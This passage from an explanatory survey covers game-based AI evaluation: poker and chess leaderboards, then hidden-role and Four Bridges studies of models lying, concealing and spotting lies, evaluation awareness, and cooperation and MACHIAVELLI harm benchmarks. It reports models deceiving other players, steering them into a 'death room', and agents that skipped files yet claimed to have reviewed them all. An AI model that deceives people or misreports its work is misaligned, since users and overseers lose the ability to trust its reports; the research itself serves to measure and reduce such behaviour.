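The edge is the player's true average winnings per hand, and the standard deviation measures how much winnings vary from hand to hand. For example, if the edge is 0.1 big blinds per hand and the standard deviation is 10, the formula gives 196², or about 38,000 hands. With that many hands, the 95% margin of error is as large as the edge, so a tester would still miss the advantage about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 78,000 hands, and detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many hands.

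Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play one another, reduces luck with a method from bridge and computer poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software shuffles the cards for 100 hands in advance and has two models play them twice, swapping seats and cards for the second run. If one model gets aces against kings in the first run, its opponent gets the aces in the second. Some luck remains because the models play the hands differently and end up in different situations.

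Each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands over its 180,000 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 54. If the hands were independent, an interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 15 big blinds per hand, so the illustrative 10 is not too high.

A tester can also estimate the luck in a result and subtract it, as Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) do in *AIVAT*. Whenever a card is dealt, their method compares the estimated value of the player's position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt. It then subtracts the difference from the player's result. These differences average out to zero, so poor estimates leave some noise without biasing the result. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* uses the method and reports reaching the same statistical significance with a tenth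 of the hands.

### Kaggle Game Arena's first three games

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, launched Game Arena in August 2025. Eight models played a knockout chess exhibition, but one unlucky match can eliminate a strong player, so Google based the ranking on a separate tournament in which every model played every other model many times. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of Werewolf and poker.

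In chess, the harness gives a model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that makes an illegal move gets up to three more tries, without being told what was wrong, and loses the game if they all fail. In the published tournament, each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in half of them. A Bradley-Terry fit turned the results into ratings, with the weakest model set at zero.

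In poker, the two players start every hand with 100 big blinds. They see the full record of earlier hands in the 100-hand match, including the cards the opponent would normally have kept hidden, so they can learn each other's habits. The prompt tells them to play close to the equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit a weakness.

Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to eliminate, and each day all the survivors debate and vote someone out. Among the other six players, a seer can investigate one player a night and a doctor can protect one. A model's win rate partly reflects the roles it drew. In trials where Gemini 3 Pro played every role, the villagers' side won 73% of games under the standard rules. The designers changed the rules until that figure fell to 57%.

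Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then adapted the equilibrium rating. One imaginary player chooses a role and two others each choose a model, and the first earns more when the two models' win rates in that role differ more. This stops the ordinary villager role, which fills four of the eight seats, from dominating the rating. But each win rate is averaged over whichever models filled the other seats, so extra copies of one model could still affect it. The choice of method made little difference here, since Elo ratings and two voting methods put the eight models in the same order.

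| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf equilibrium rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | −1.31% |
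| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 | |

The gap in chess ratings between Gemini 3 Pro and o3 corresponds to an expected score of 86% for the higher-rated model. The 28-point gap between the two Gemini models is well within the margin of error. According to a chess engine's analysis, the models were about level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries a game because of illegal moves, mostly in the later stages. Nearly every game began with the Sicilian Defence, so the testers ran a second tournament from 20 different openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

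The two Gemini models led the chess and Werewolf rankings but came sixth and eighth out of ten in the published poker results, although The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they led every ranking.

Grok 4's third place in poker shows how much an average can depend on the choice of opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its high average came from large wins in a few matchups. It might have ranked lower if GPT-5 mini had not been in the field.

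### Ten games and one leaderboard

The arena has since grown, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined ranking across ten games. These are chess, poker, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action (a game of joining up one's pieces), Dark Hex (a connection game with hidden moves), a bargaining game, and two team games, one based on word clues and the other on collecting coins. Werewolf is not included. The results cover 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

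The early tournaments gave every pair the same number of games, which wasted money on matchups with an obvious winner. The new scheduler estimates how confident it can be about which of two models is stronger:

q = Φ(|d| ÷ √V)

Here d is the gap between the fitted strengths, V is the variance of that gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair keeps its full quota of games up to q = 0.95. Above that, the share it keeps is 1 − (20 × (q − 0.95))³. A pair with a quota of 100 and q = 0.98 plays 78 games, and a pair with q close to 1 keeps almost none of its quota.

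The scheduler ran 147,015 games instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The team tested the scheduler by replaying it on a complete chess tournament between 18 models, where it produced almost the same ranking from 24% of the games. Nobody has run this test on real results from the other nine games.

For the combined leaderboard, the team fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games and weighted the results so that each game counts equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon gives it an expected score of 59% against Argon.

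Carbon's rating comes from nine games because it has not played poker, which may have helped it. Among the 28 models with poker ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last, although Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth. GPT-6 Astra, which played all ten games, leads at poker.

Equal weighting also brings back the problem of the second rock, because five of the ten games are two-player board games in which both sides see everything. A model that is good at such games gets credit for much the same ability several times. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their weights ignore this redundancy. They tried six other ways of combining the games, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. The leading group therefore seems stable, but the exact order depends more on the formula.

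Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models that compete in the arena, so Kelly's description of the platform as independent is hard to accept. The published results don't suggest that Google has rigged anything. Google's best chess model was among the losers at poker in the company's own report, and outsiders can inspect the harnesses and game records. But Google chooses the games, prompts and weights, and each choice can unintentionally favour some models. Having an outside body pick the games would remove most of this concern.

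### From one game to another, and to mathematics

A leaderboard is more useful if its ratings predict something beyond the games on it. Predicting results in other games is a modest first test. Across the 28 models with poker ratings, the rank correlation between chess and checkers is 0.57. Between chess and poker it is 0.34, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. A chess rating therefore gives some idea of how well a model will play checkers, but not much idea of how well it will play poker.

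Two models can also reach similar overall ratings with different strengths. When the combined leaderboard had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart. Opus 5 won their matchups in the board games other than chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82. Someone choosing between them for a particular job would learn more from the results for each game than from the overall ratings.

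A low rating may not reflect weak play. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, came last of 39 in one of the ten games. In that game, it produced more than twice as much text per turn as any other model. It may have repeatedly hit a time or length limit, but we can't distinguish that from bad moves using the rating alone.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) deals with this problem by separating the chance that a match ends early, because a model times out or keeps making invalid moves, from the chances of a win, draw or loss in a match played to the end. Like clembench's separate measures of completion rate and average quality, this shows whether a model needs more reliable output or better play.

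The researchers fitted this model to about 38,000 TextArena matches involving 57 models and 30 games, including matches with human players. Each model and each game gets a position in a shared space with a few dimensions of skill. These dimensions come from the match results, whereas TextArena's designers assigned its skill tags by hand. A dimension found this way has no obvious name, so someone still has to work out what it measures.

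According to the framework's abstract, these skills can predict performance on other tasks, such as solving mathematical problems, but the abstract gives no figure for the accuracy. Even a high correlation would leave the cause unclear, as it did with lmgame-Bench. If game results and mathematics scores each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A developer could then use game results to estimate a model's mathematical ability, but any other broad test might work just as well.

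A stricter check would use game results to predict the mathematics scores of new models left out of the fit, then compare those predictions with ones based on a simple measure such as release date or an existing benchmark. If the game results predicted the scores better, they would contain information that the simple measure lacks. This would not show that practice at games makes a model better at mathematics. To test that, a developer has to train a model on games and compare its mathematics scores before and after.

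## Testing whether models lie and detect lies

A Werewolf rating such as Game Arena's measures how often a model's side wins, not whether the model lied. A werewolf can also survive by keeping quiet while the villagers accuse one another, so researchers studying deception have to look at what the players say.

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and the video game Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Outside a game, it is often hard to tell whether a statement is true, and even harder to tell whether the speaker knew. In a hidden-role game, the environment assigns the roles and can record what every player did and saw, so a researcher can check both for many statements.

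### One round of Werewolf

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play Werewolf with the same mix of eight players as Game Arena. Suppose Ana and Ben are the werewolves and Cho is the seer. At night, the werewolves choose to kill Dev, a villager. The doctor protects someone else, and Cho inspects Ben and learns his role.

In the morning, the game announces Dev's death and the debate begins. Cho tells the group that she is the seer and that Ben is a werewolf. Ben answers that he is the real seer and that he inspected Cho and found that she is a werewolf. Ana says that Cho seems nervous. Four of the seven survivors, a majority, then vote to exile Cho.

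| What the log holds | Example | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Ben writes that he must discredit Cho before the vote | Ben's stated plan |
| Public claims | Ben says that he is the seer | The claim is false, and Ben knew it |
| | Ana says that Cho seems nervous | Very little, because this is an opinion |
| Votes | Two innocent players vote against Cho | Who may have believed Ben |
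| Outcome | The werewolves go on to win or lose | Which side did better overall |

A false statement isn't always a lie. A villager who defends Ben is wrong but may be sincere, and the log can show that this villager had no way of knowing Ben's role. The private reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also text that the harness prompts the model to write, and it may not contain the real causes of the model's choice.

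### Four ways to measure deception

Win rate is the simplest measure, and early studies relied on it. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), Gemini and GPT models played ten games per pairing. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 in the final, though ten games are far too few to separate players of similar strength. Win rate also depends heavily on how well the honest side shares what it knows. In a simulation by Bailis and colleagues, the villagers won 1.2% of games when nobody exchanged information, and every game when the seer announced each werewolf it found and everyone believed it.

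The share of false statements is closer to what most people mean by lying, but a player can mislead others without saying anything false. Ana's remark about Cho may have done as much damage as Ben's lie. A model that speaks vaguely will look honest on this measure.

It is harder to observe whether a liar is believed. After every speech, Bailis and colleagues asked the players how they would vote if the debate ended there, which shows how each speech moved the group. But this measures persuasion by honest players as well as by liars. For example, when a GPT-4o seer correctly named a werewolf, the group exiled that werewolf 91% of the time, while Gemini Flash's seers never got the werewolf they named exiled. A clumsy liar can also look skilled if the listeners are gullible.

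Accuracy at spotting lies depends on how common lies are. An invented example shows how far the four measures can disagree. Two models each play ten games as a werewolf and make 200 statements that the log can check:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 120 | 20 |
| False statements that listeners believed | 30 | 16 |
| Games won | 1 | 6 |

Model A lies in 60% of its statements and hardly ever wins, while Model B lies in 10% and wins most of its games. Listeners believe 80% of B's lies and only 25% of A's, yet A still leaves them with almost twice as many false beliefs. A is therefore the greater concern for someone deciding whether to trust a model's reports, and B for someone worried about skilful manipulation. A listener who can't tell lies from true statements, and so calls every statement a lie, is still right about 60% of A's statements and 10% of B's.

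### What models say and do in a deceptive role

Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games of WOLF and tried to label every public statement. The speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive and whether it involved omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players rated how suspicious they found the statement. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10 and the other 20 ended without a winner.

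WOLF's labels rely on speakers' own reports of deception, so they make poor use of the game's main advantage, which is its record of the truth. Werewolves called 76% of their own statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers, who have little reason to lie, did so for 71%. The villagers seem to have counted caution and holding back as deception. The paper's figures also conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and says werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, while the table with the 76% figure covers 324 statements. WOLF's design is therefore more useful than its evidence on how often models lie.

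In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks on a map while impostors try to kill them unseen, and the survivors meet to discuss who the impostors are. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. They used a Gemini model to sort deceptive speech into three kinds. Equivocation, or vague and noncommittal talk, made up 91.2% of it, outright falsehoods 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The model could not classify the rest. None of the three kinds predicted which side won.

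An impostor that equivocates might say that it was somewhere near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. Such a statement may be a careful evasion or just how Llama 3.2 usually talks. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had much less to hide, so at least some of it was probably the model's usual style. Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpret it as a response to pressure. However, games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

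A text-only game leaves out deception by action, such as pretending to work or walking away from a body. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Among Us inside the block-building game Minecraft, where models receive images and move through a three-dimensional space. Each match had two impostors and six crewmates. Two of the researchers drew up a list of 23 deceptive acts from 48 recorded matches, and a language model then labelled these acts in later matches.

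Over 192 matches, the acts that correlated most with an impostor win were killing without witnesses (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Inventing an alibi had a correlation of about zero. The rules partly explain this result, because impostors win by killing, and each kill gives them a chance to do it unseen and flee. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts may simply be good play. In another 1,152 matches between twelve models, the models that won most as impostors also tended to win most as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), so general skill at the game seems to explain much of the difference between good and bad impostors.

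The harness, the software around a model, also affected the results. When Ahn and colleagues changed only the crewmates' memory and planning modules, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25% in matches between copies of GPT-4.1-mini but rose from 44% to 52% in matches between copies of Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as an impostor therefore reflects its opponents' software as well as its own skill at deception.

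### How well models spot liars

In WOLF, players judged other players' statements correctly 52% of the time. Since speakers had labelled 69% of statements deceptive, a player who called everything deceptive would have scored 69%. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, hardly better than the 69% expected from flagging at random. By the end of the games, villagers suspected the seer and the doctor, who were on their side, more than they suspected the werewolves. The seer and the doctor often hold information back to protect themselves, and the villagers apparently mistook this for guilt.

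Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether such results are bad. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people recruited online. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo, with the roles removed, and asked it to name the two mafia players:

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
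| Expected from random guesses | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |

The evidence is too weak to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people do. The detector made 198 guesses, and even if these were independent, the gap of six percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. They were not independent, because the detector read the same games at several stages. GPT-4o players also averaged 110 words a message while people averaged six, so the detector may have had more trouble with the models' style than with their lies. The study does show that hidden mafia players leave some traces of their role in the transcripts, both in games between models and in games between people.

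It is less clear what those traces consist of. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between twelve models. It compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because seers and other special roles have particular things to say. The werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. They also scored as more emotional on an emotion dictionary, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

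Five language models then guessed a speaker's side from a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, against 50% for chance. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, so these results don't measure lie detection. They also trained a simple text classifier, which separated the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy. The same kind of classifier separated special roles on the villagers' side from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, although both groups are on the honest side, so a detector can score well by recognising how a role talks.

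### Skill at lying and willingness to lie

The main objection to these tests is that the rules allow lying. Players assigned the role of werewolf are supposed to hide it. On this view, Werewolf measures how well a model can deceive but provides almost no evidence about whether it would deceive a user who trusted it, just as playing a thief doesn't suggest that an actor is more likely to steal.

The objection holds for the studies described so far. Skill at lying still matters, because a model that cannot keep up a false story is less dangerous than one that can. But win rates as a werewolf are not a sound basis for ranking models by honesty. Researchers have proposed three responses to the objection and carried them out to different degrees.

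One approach is to remove the instruction to deceive. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) has four models choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". Only one player, the informed player, learns which room is deadly. The players talk and then each choose a room. A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share one score 1 each, and a larger group gets nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point.

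The informed player does not need to deceive anyone. It can warn the others and still claim a food room, and the group can then score up to 6 points, compared with 5 if somebody enters the death room. The drawback of a warning is that four players then compete for three rooms.

Eight recent models each took the informed role 49 times. They deceived the others in 73% of games, but rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad and includes silence. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about the rooms or the player's own knowledge. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the death room. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player, Opus 5 in 90% of its games and Fable 5 in 82%.

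The Four Bridges prompt still gives some permission to deceive, because it tells all players to maximise their score and tells the informed player that its knowledge is secret. But every model got the same prompt, and Terra openly named the death room in 78% of its games while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, deceived in 90%. Skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since informed players got a food room to themselves about equally often whether or not they deceived. Four Bridges therefore seems to come closer than Werewolf to measuring willingness to deceive.

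That willingness varied greatly with the situation. In another version, where everyone knew that one player was informed but not which one, Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed high. The number of games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, mainly because informed players denied knowing anything when others asked, so a single deception rate would hide both changes.

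Two of the hidden-role studies also varied their instructions. Ahn and colleagues gave some impostors only the rules and their role, and gave others deceptive tactics with worked examples. The tactics made no significant difference to how often impostors won, so the models did not need to be taught to deceive. Cui and colleagues had six models continue the same public conversations, either as a villager or as a werewolf told to speak like a villager. The models used more words expressing certainty as werewolves. Both experiments still assigned a deceptive role. None of these studies compared how the same models played one game when they were allowed to lie, when lying was not mentioned, and when they were told to be honest. That comparison would answer the objection more directly.

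Another reply is to check whether models that deceive in the game are also dishonest outside it. Casey and colleagues have indirect evidence. They applied two methods for making models more honest to Qwen3.6-27B. Members of the team had helped to develop both methods on scenarios outside games. One shifts the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, and the other trains the model to stay honest under pressure. The strongest version of the first method cut the model's deception rate from 86% to zero, and the second method cut it to 6%. This suggests that deception in the game has something in common with dishonesty elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the models that deceived most in Four Bridges would also deceive their users most. To find that out, researchers would need to rank the same models by how much they deceive in the game and in ordinary work.

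The third reply is to study detection. Detecting lies doesn't require lying, so the question of permission doesn't arise for the detector. WOLF, the Mafia comparison and the Chinese Werewolf analysis all study detection, and *AVCORP* (2026) adds dialogue labelled for deceptive tactics, which developers can use to train detectors. However, a detector may learn the habits of players who have permission to lie, and a model that deceives on its own initiative may not have those habits.

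Four Bridges also shows that an honest warning is of limited use if the other players don't believe it. When the informed player named the death room, at least one other player still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of the other games. Players who openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room about twice as often as those who didn't. Training models only to be suspicious could make this problem worse.

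### Whether training on these games teaches deception

Developers can also train models on hidden-role games by rewarding them for winning. This rewards successful lies, and the habit of lying might carry over to a model's other work. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, imitate the winning turns of stronger models in three such games, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Afterwards, they tested it on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to.

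| Share of AI-LieDar dialogues | Before any game training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright falsehood | 62% | 47% | 31% |
| Partial lie (concealment or evasion) | | 27% | 45% |

Reinforcement learning did not significantly change the share of truthful replies. The model told fewer outright lies but concealed and evaded more. Similarly, as a hidden player in the games, it made fewer statements that it knew to be false but more often accused players it knew to be innocent, doing so in 40% of its speeches compared with 22% before reinforcement learning. He and colleagues point out that the game record can refute a false factual claim but not an accusation.

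The worry is partly justified, because the training made the model's deception on AI-LieDar harder to catch, though not more frequent. A tester who counted only false statements would have recorded an improvement. The evidence comes from one small model and one outside test. The model's win rate as a hidden player stayed at 37.5% against an opponent it hadn't met in training, so it had probably learned how to fool one particular opponent. The training also rewarded honest roles for sharing information, so its effect on honesty may depend on how often the model plays each side.

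### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for any test of honesty because a model might behave well only when it expects someone to be checking. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

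A model can easily tell that Werewolf is a game, because the prompt names it and explains its rules. Four Bridges has no familiar name, but its points and a room that kills players also make it recognizable as a game. Recognizing the game could bias the results in either direction. Casey and colleagues expect a model that suspects a test to deceive less, which would make their 73% too low as a guide to real use. But a model may also deceive more freely in a game because it treats the victims as fictional, which would make the figure too high. Casey and colleagues accept that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deception in a game.

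In one experiment, researchers told the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5 changed its behaviour much, deceiving in 76% of games instead of all of them. The other models may have treated the deaths as make-believe or cared more about their score than about the other players, and the game can't show which.

A less obvious test would hide the same conflict inside ordinary work. Casey and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they claimed to have reviewed them all or concealed the gap. Nobody had given them a role that called for deception. Such a test gives researchers less control than a game does, but the environment can still record which files an agent opened, so researchers can check the agent's report against that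 record.

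## Testing cooperation, harm to others and rule-breaking

A player can gain at other people's expense without lying, by taking more than a fair share, hurting someone or breaking the rules. Researchers usually test for selfishness with mixed-motive games, because the record shows what each player gave and took. They need other kinds of games to test for harm and rule-breaking.

### The public goods game

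In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes c earns:

payoff = e − c + (m × C) ÷ n

Here e is the endowment, m the multiplier, C the total of all contributions and n the number of players.

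Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. A contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins for the group, of which the giver gets back 0.4:

| Players who contribute all 10 coins | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| One | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| None | | 10 | 40 |

In a public goods game, a player earns more by contributing nothing to the shared pot, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all contribute than if nobody does. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem for two players, and game theorists call both games social dilemmas. When people play the public goods game for ten rounds, they typically contribute about half their endowment at first and around 15% by the end.

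Small changes to a game's rules can greatly alter the stakes. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents contribute a share of their current wealth, contributions are tripled, and wealth carries over between rounds. If everyone contributes everything, 10 tokens grow to 590,490 in ten rounds. Contribution rates from that game aren't comparable with those from games that give players a new endowment each round.

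### GPT-4 in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 earned the largest share of the available points. It did well in prisoner's dilemmas, mostly by defecting.

One of GPT-4's opponents was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. In this version, mutual cooperation paid 8 points each, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got nothing. GPT-4 therefore scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had cooperated throughout, but the two players together earned 100 points instead of 154. Whether GPT-4 played well depends on whether the aim was to maximise its own score or to cooperate.

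The researchers changed the order of the options, their labels, the units of the payoffs and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. It started cooperating again when they told it in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes.

GPT-4 had a different problem in the "battle of the sexes", where two players score only if they choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a program that alternated. By the fifth round it could predict the program's next move correctly, and it began to alternate when the researchers made it state a prediction before each choice.

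The team then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. People who faced the version that predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated with it more often in the battle of the sexes, and pairs cooperated slightly more in the prisoner's dilemma. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models on the coordination game. Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated play, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

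### Shared resources and contests

In 2024 Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month, 10 per agent, indefinitely. If each agent takes 15, 25 tonnes remain. The stock then doubles to 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the next month.

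The agents could discuss their catches, but most models of the time still exhausted the resource. Even the best model sustained it for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed much of the failure to poor reasoning about long-term effects, so overfishing in GovSim isn't necessarily a sign of greed. Groups did better when the agents considered what would happen if everyone took the same amount.

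The Concordia contest used less familiar situations, including workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested agents from 25 teams on scenarios the teams had not seen. Sometimes copies of an agent made up most of the group, which showed whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders in the group. At other times the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to how the others behaved.

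The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational" reference agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared the software that teams built around it and provides little evidence about how larger models would cooperate. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

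The MindGames challenge, held at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, was much larger. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. In 7,556 of these, three players talked and then each chose to cooperate with or defect against each opponent.

The scoring makes these games poor evidence of willingness to cooperate. Only the final ranking counts, as in the ten-round version that Cheng and colleagues used. Each player who finishes with the highest total, alone or tied, gets +1, and the others get −1.

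### Newer models compared with people

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, with 25 models tested on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation rates also varied greatly between versions from the same company. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, though it was 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Affonso writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but the paper's figures imply that defection rose from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double.

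The overall cooperation rates are hard to compare because they depend on how often a model's opponents cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. The nine frontier models faced only fixed programs, such as one that copies the opponent's last move, and played each combination of game and program once. The other 16 models also played one another. GPT-5 Nano's low rate wasn't due to its opponents, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after they had cooperated.

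Models that look similar in earlier rounds differ in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for Claude, but accepts that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game. It may also have kept copying its opponent's previous move.

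Small open-weight models tend to cooperate too much to stand in for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve of them in five kinds of game, over 9,115 runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. None fell within the human range of 20% to 50%.

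The public goods game had the same return of 0.4 per contributed coin as the example above. Eight of the eleven models with full results began by contributing about as much as people do, but none ended at that level, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. When people can pay to punish low contributors, contributions usually rise. Among nine models, four contributed significantly less by the final round when they could punish one another. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that five small models cooperated more than people did. When opponents changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

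Better calibration can reduce the gap. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce people's average behaviour across a range of games. But models can match the average without behaving like the individual people. For example, a group cooperates half the time if everyone cooperates in half the rounds, or if half its members always cooperate and the rest never do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found this kind of mismatch.

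### Points against conduct in MACHIAVELLI

Text adventures allow a wider range of misconduct than social dilemmas, where the worst a player can usually do is take other players' points. In 2023 Pan, Chan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games containing more than half a million scenes. The player reads a passage, picks one of several actions and earns points for achievements in the story. A character might gain a throne by poisoning a rival or by patiently winning allies.

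The researchers had a language model label the scenes for physical harm, deception, power-seeking and other kinds of misconduct. They reported that its labels were more accurate than those of human annotators. A program can use the labels to count a player's misdeeds alongside its points. The benchmark gives this count as a percentage of the count for a player who chooses at random, so an agent with a harm score of 130 did 30% more harm than the random player.

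Agents trained only to earn points tended to behave less ethically than players that chose actions at random. Language models prompted to act morally did less harm but usually scored fewer points. Some agents improved on both measures, so a high score did not always require harm.

For *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the labelled kinds of conduct in the same games. They used the classifiers to steer an agent's choices during play, without retraining it. This steering reduced the labelled misconduct but could also lower the agent's game score, depending on how strongly they applied it. Any mistake in the labels would affect both the steering and the measure of how well it worked.

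### Negotiation and betrayal in Diplomacy

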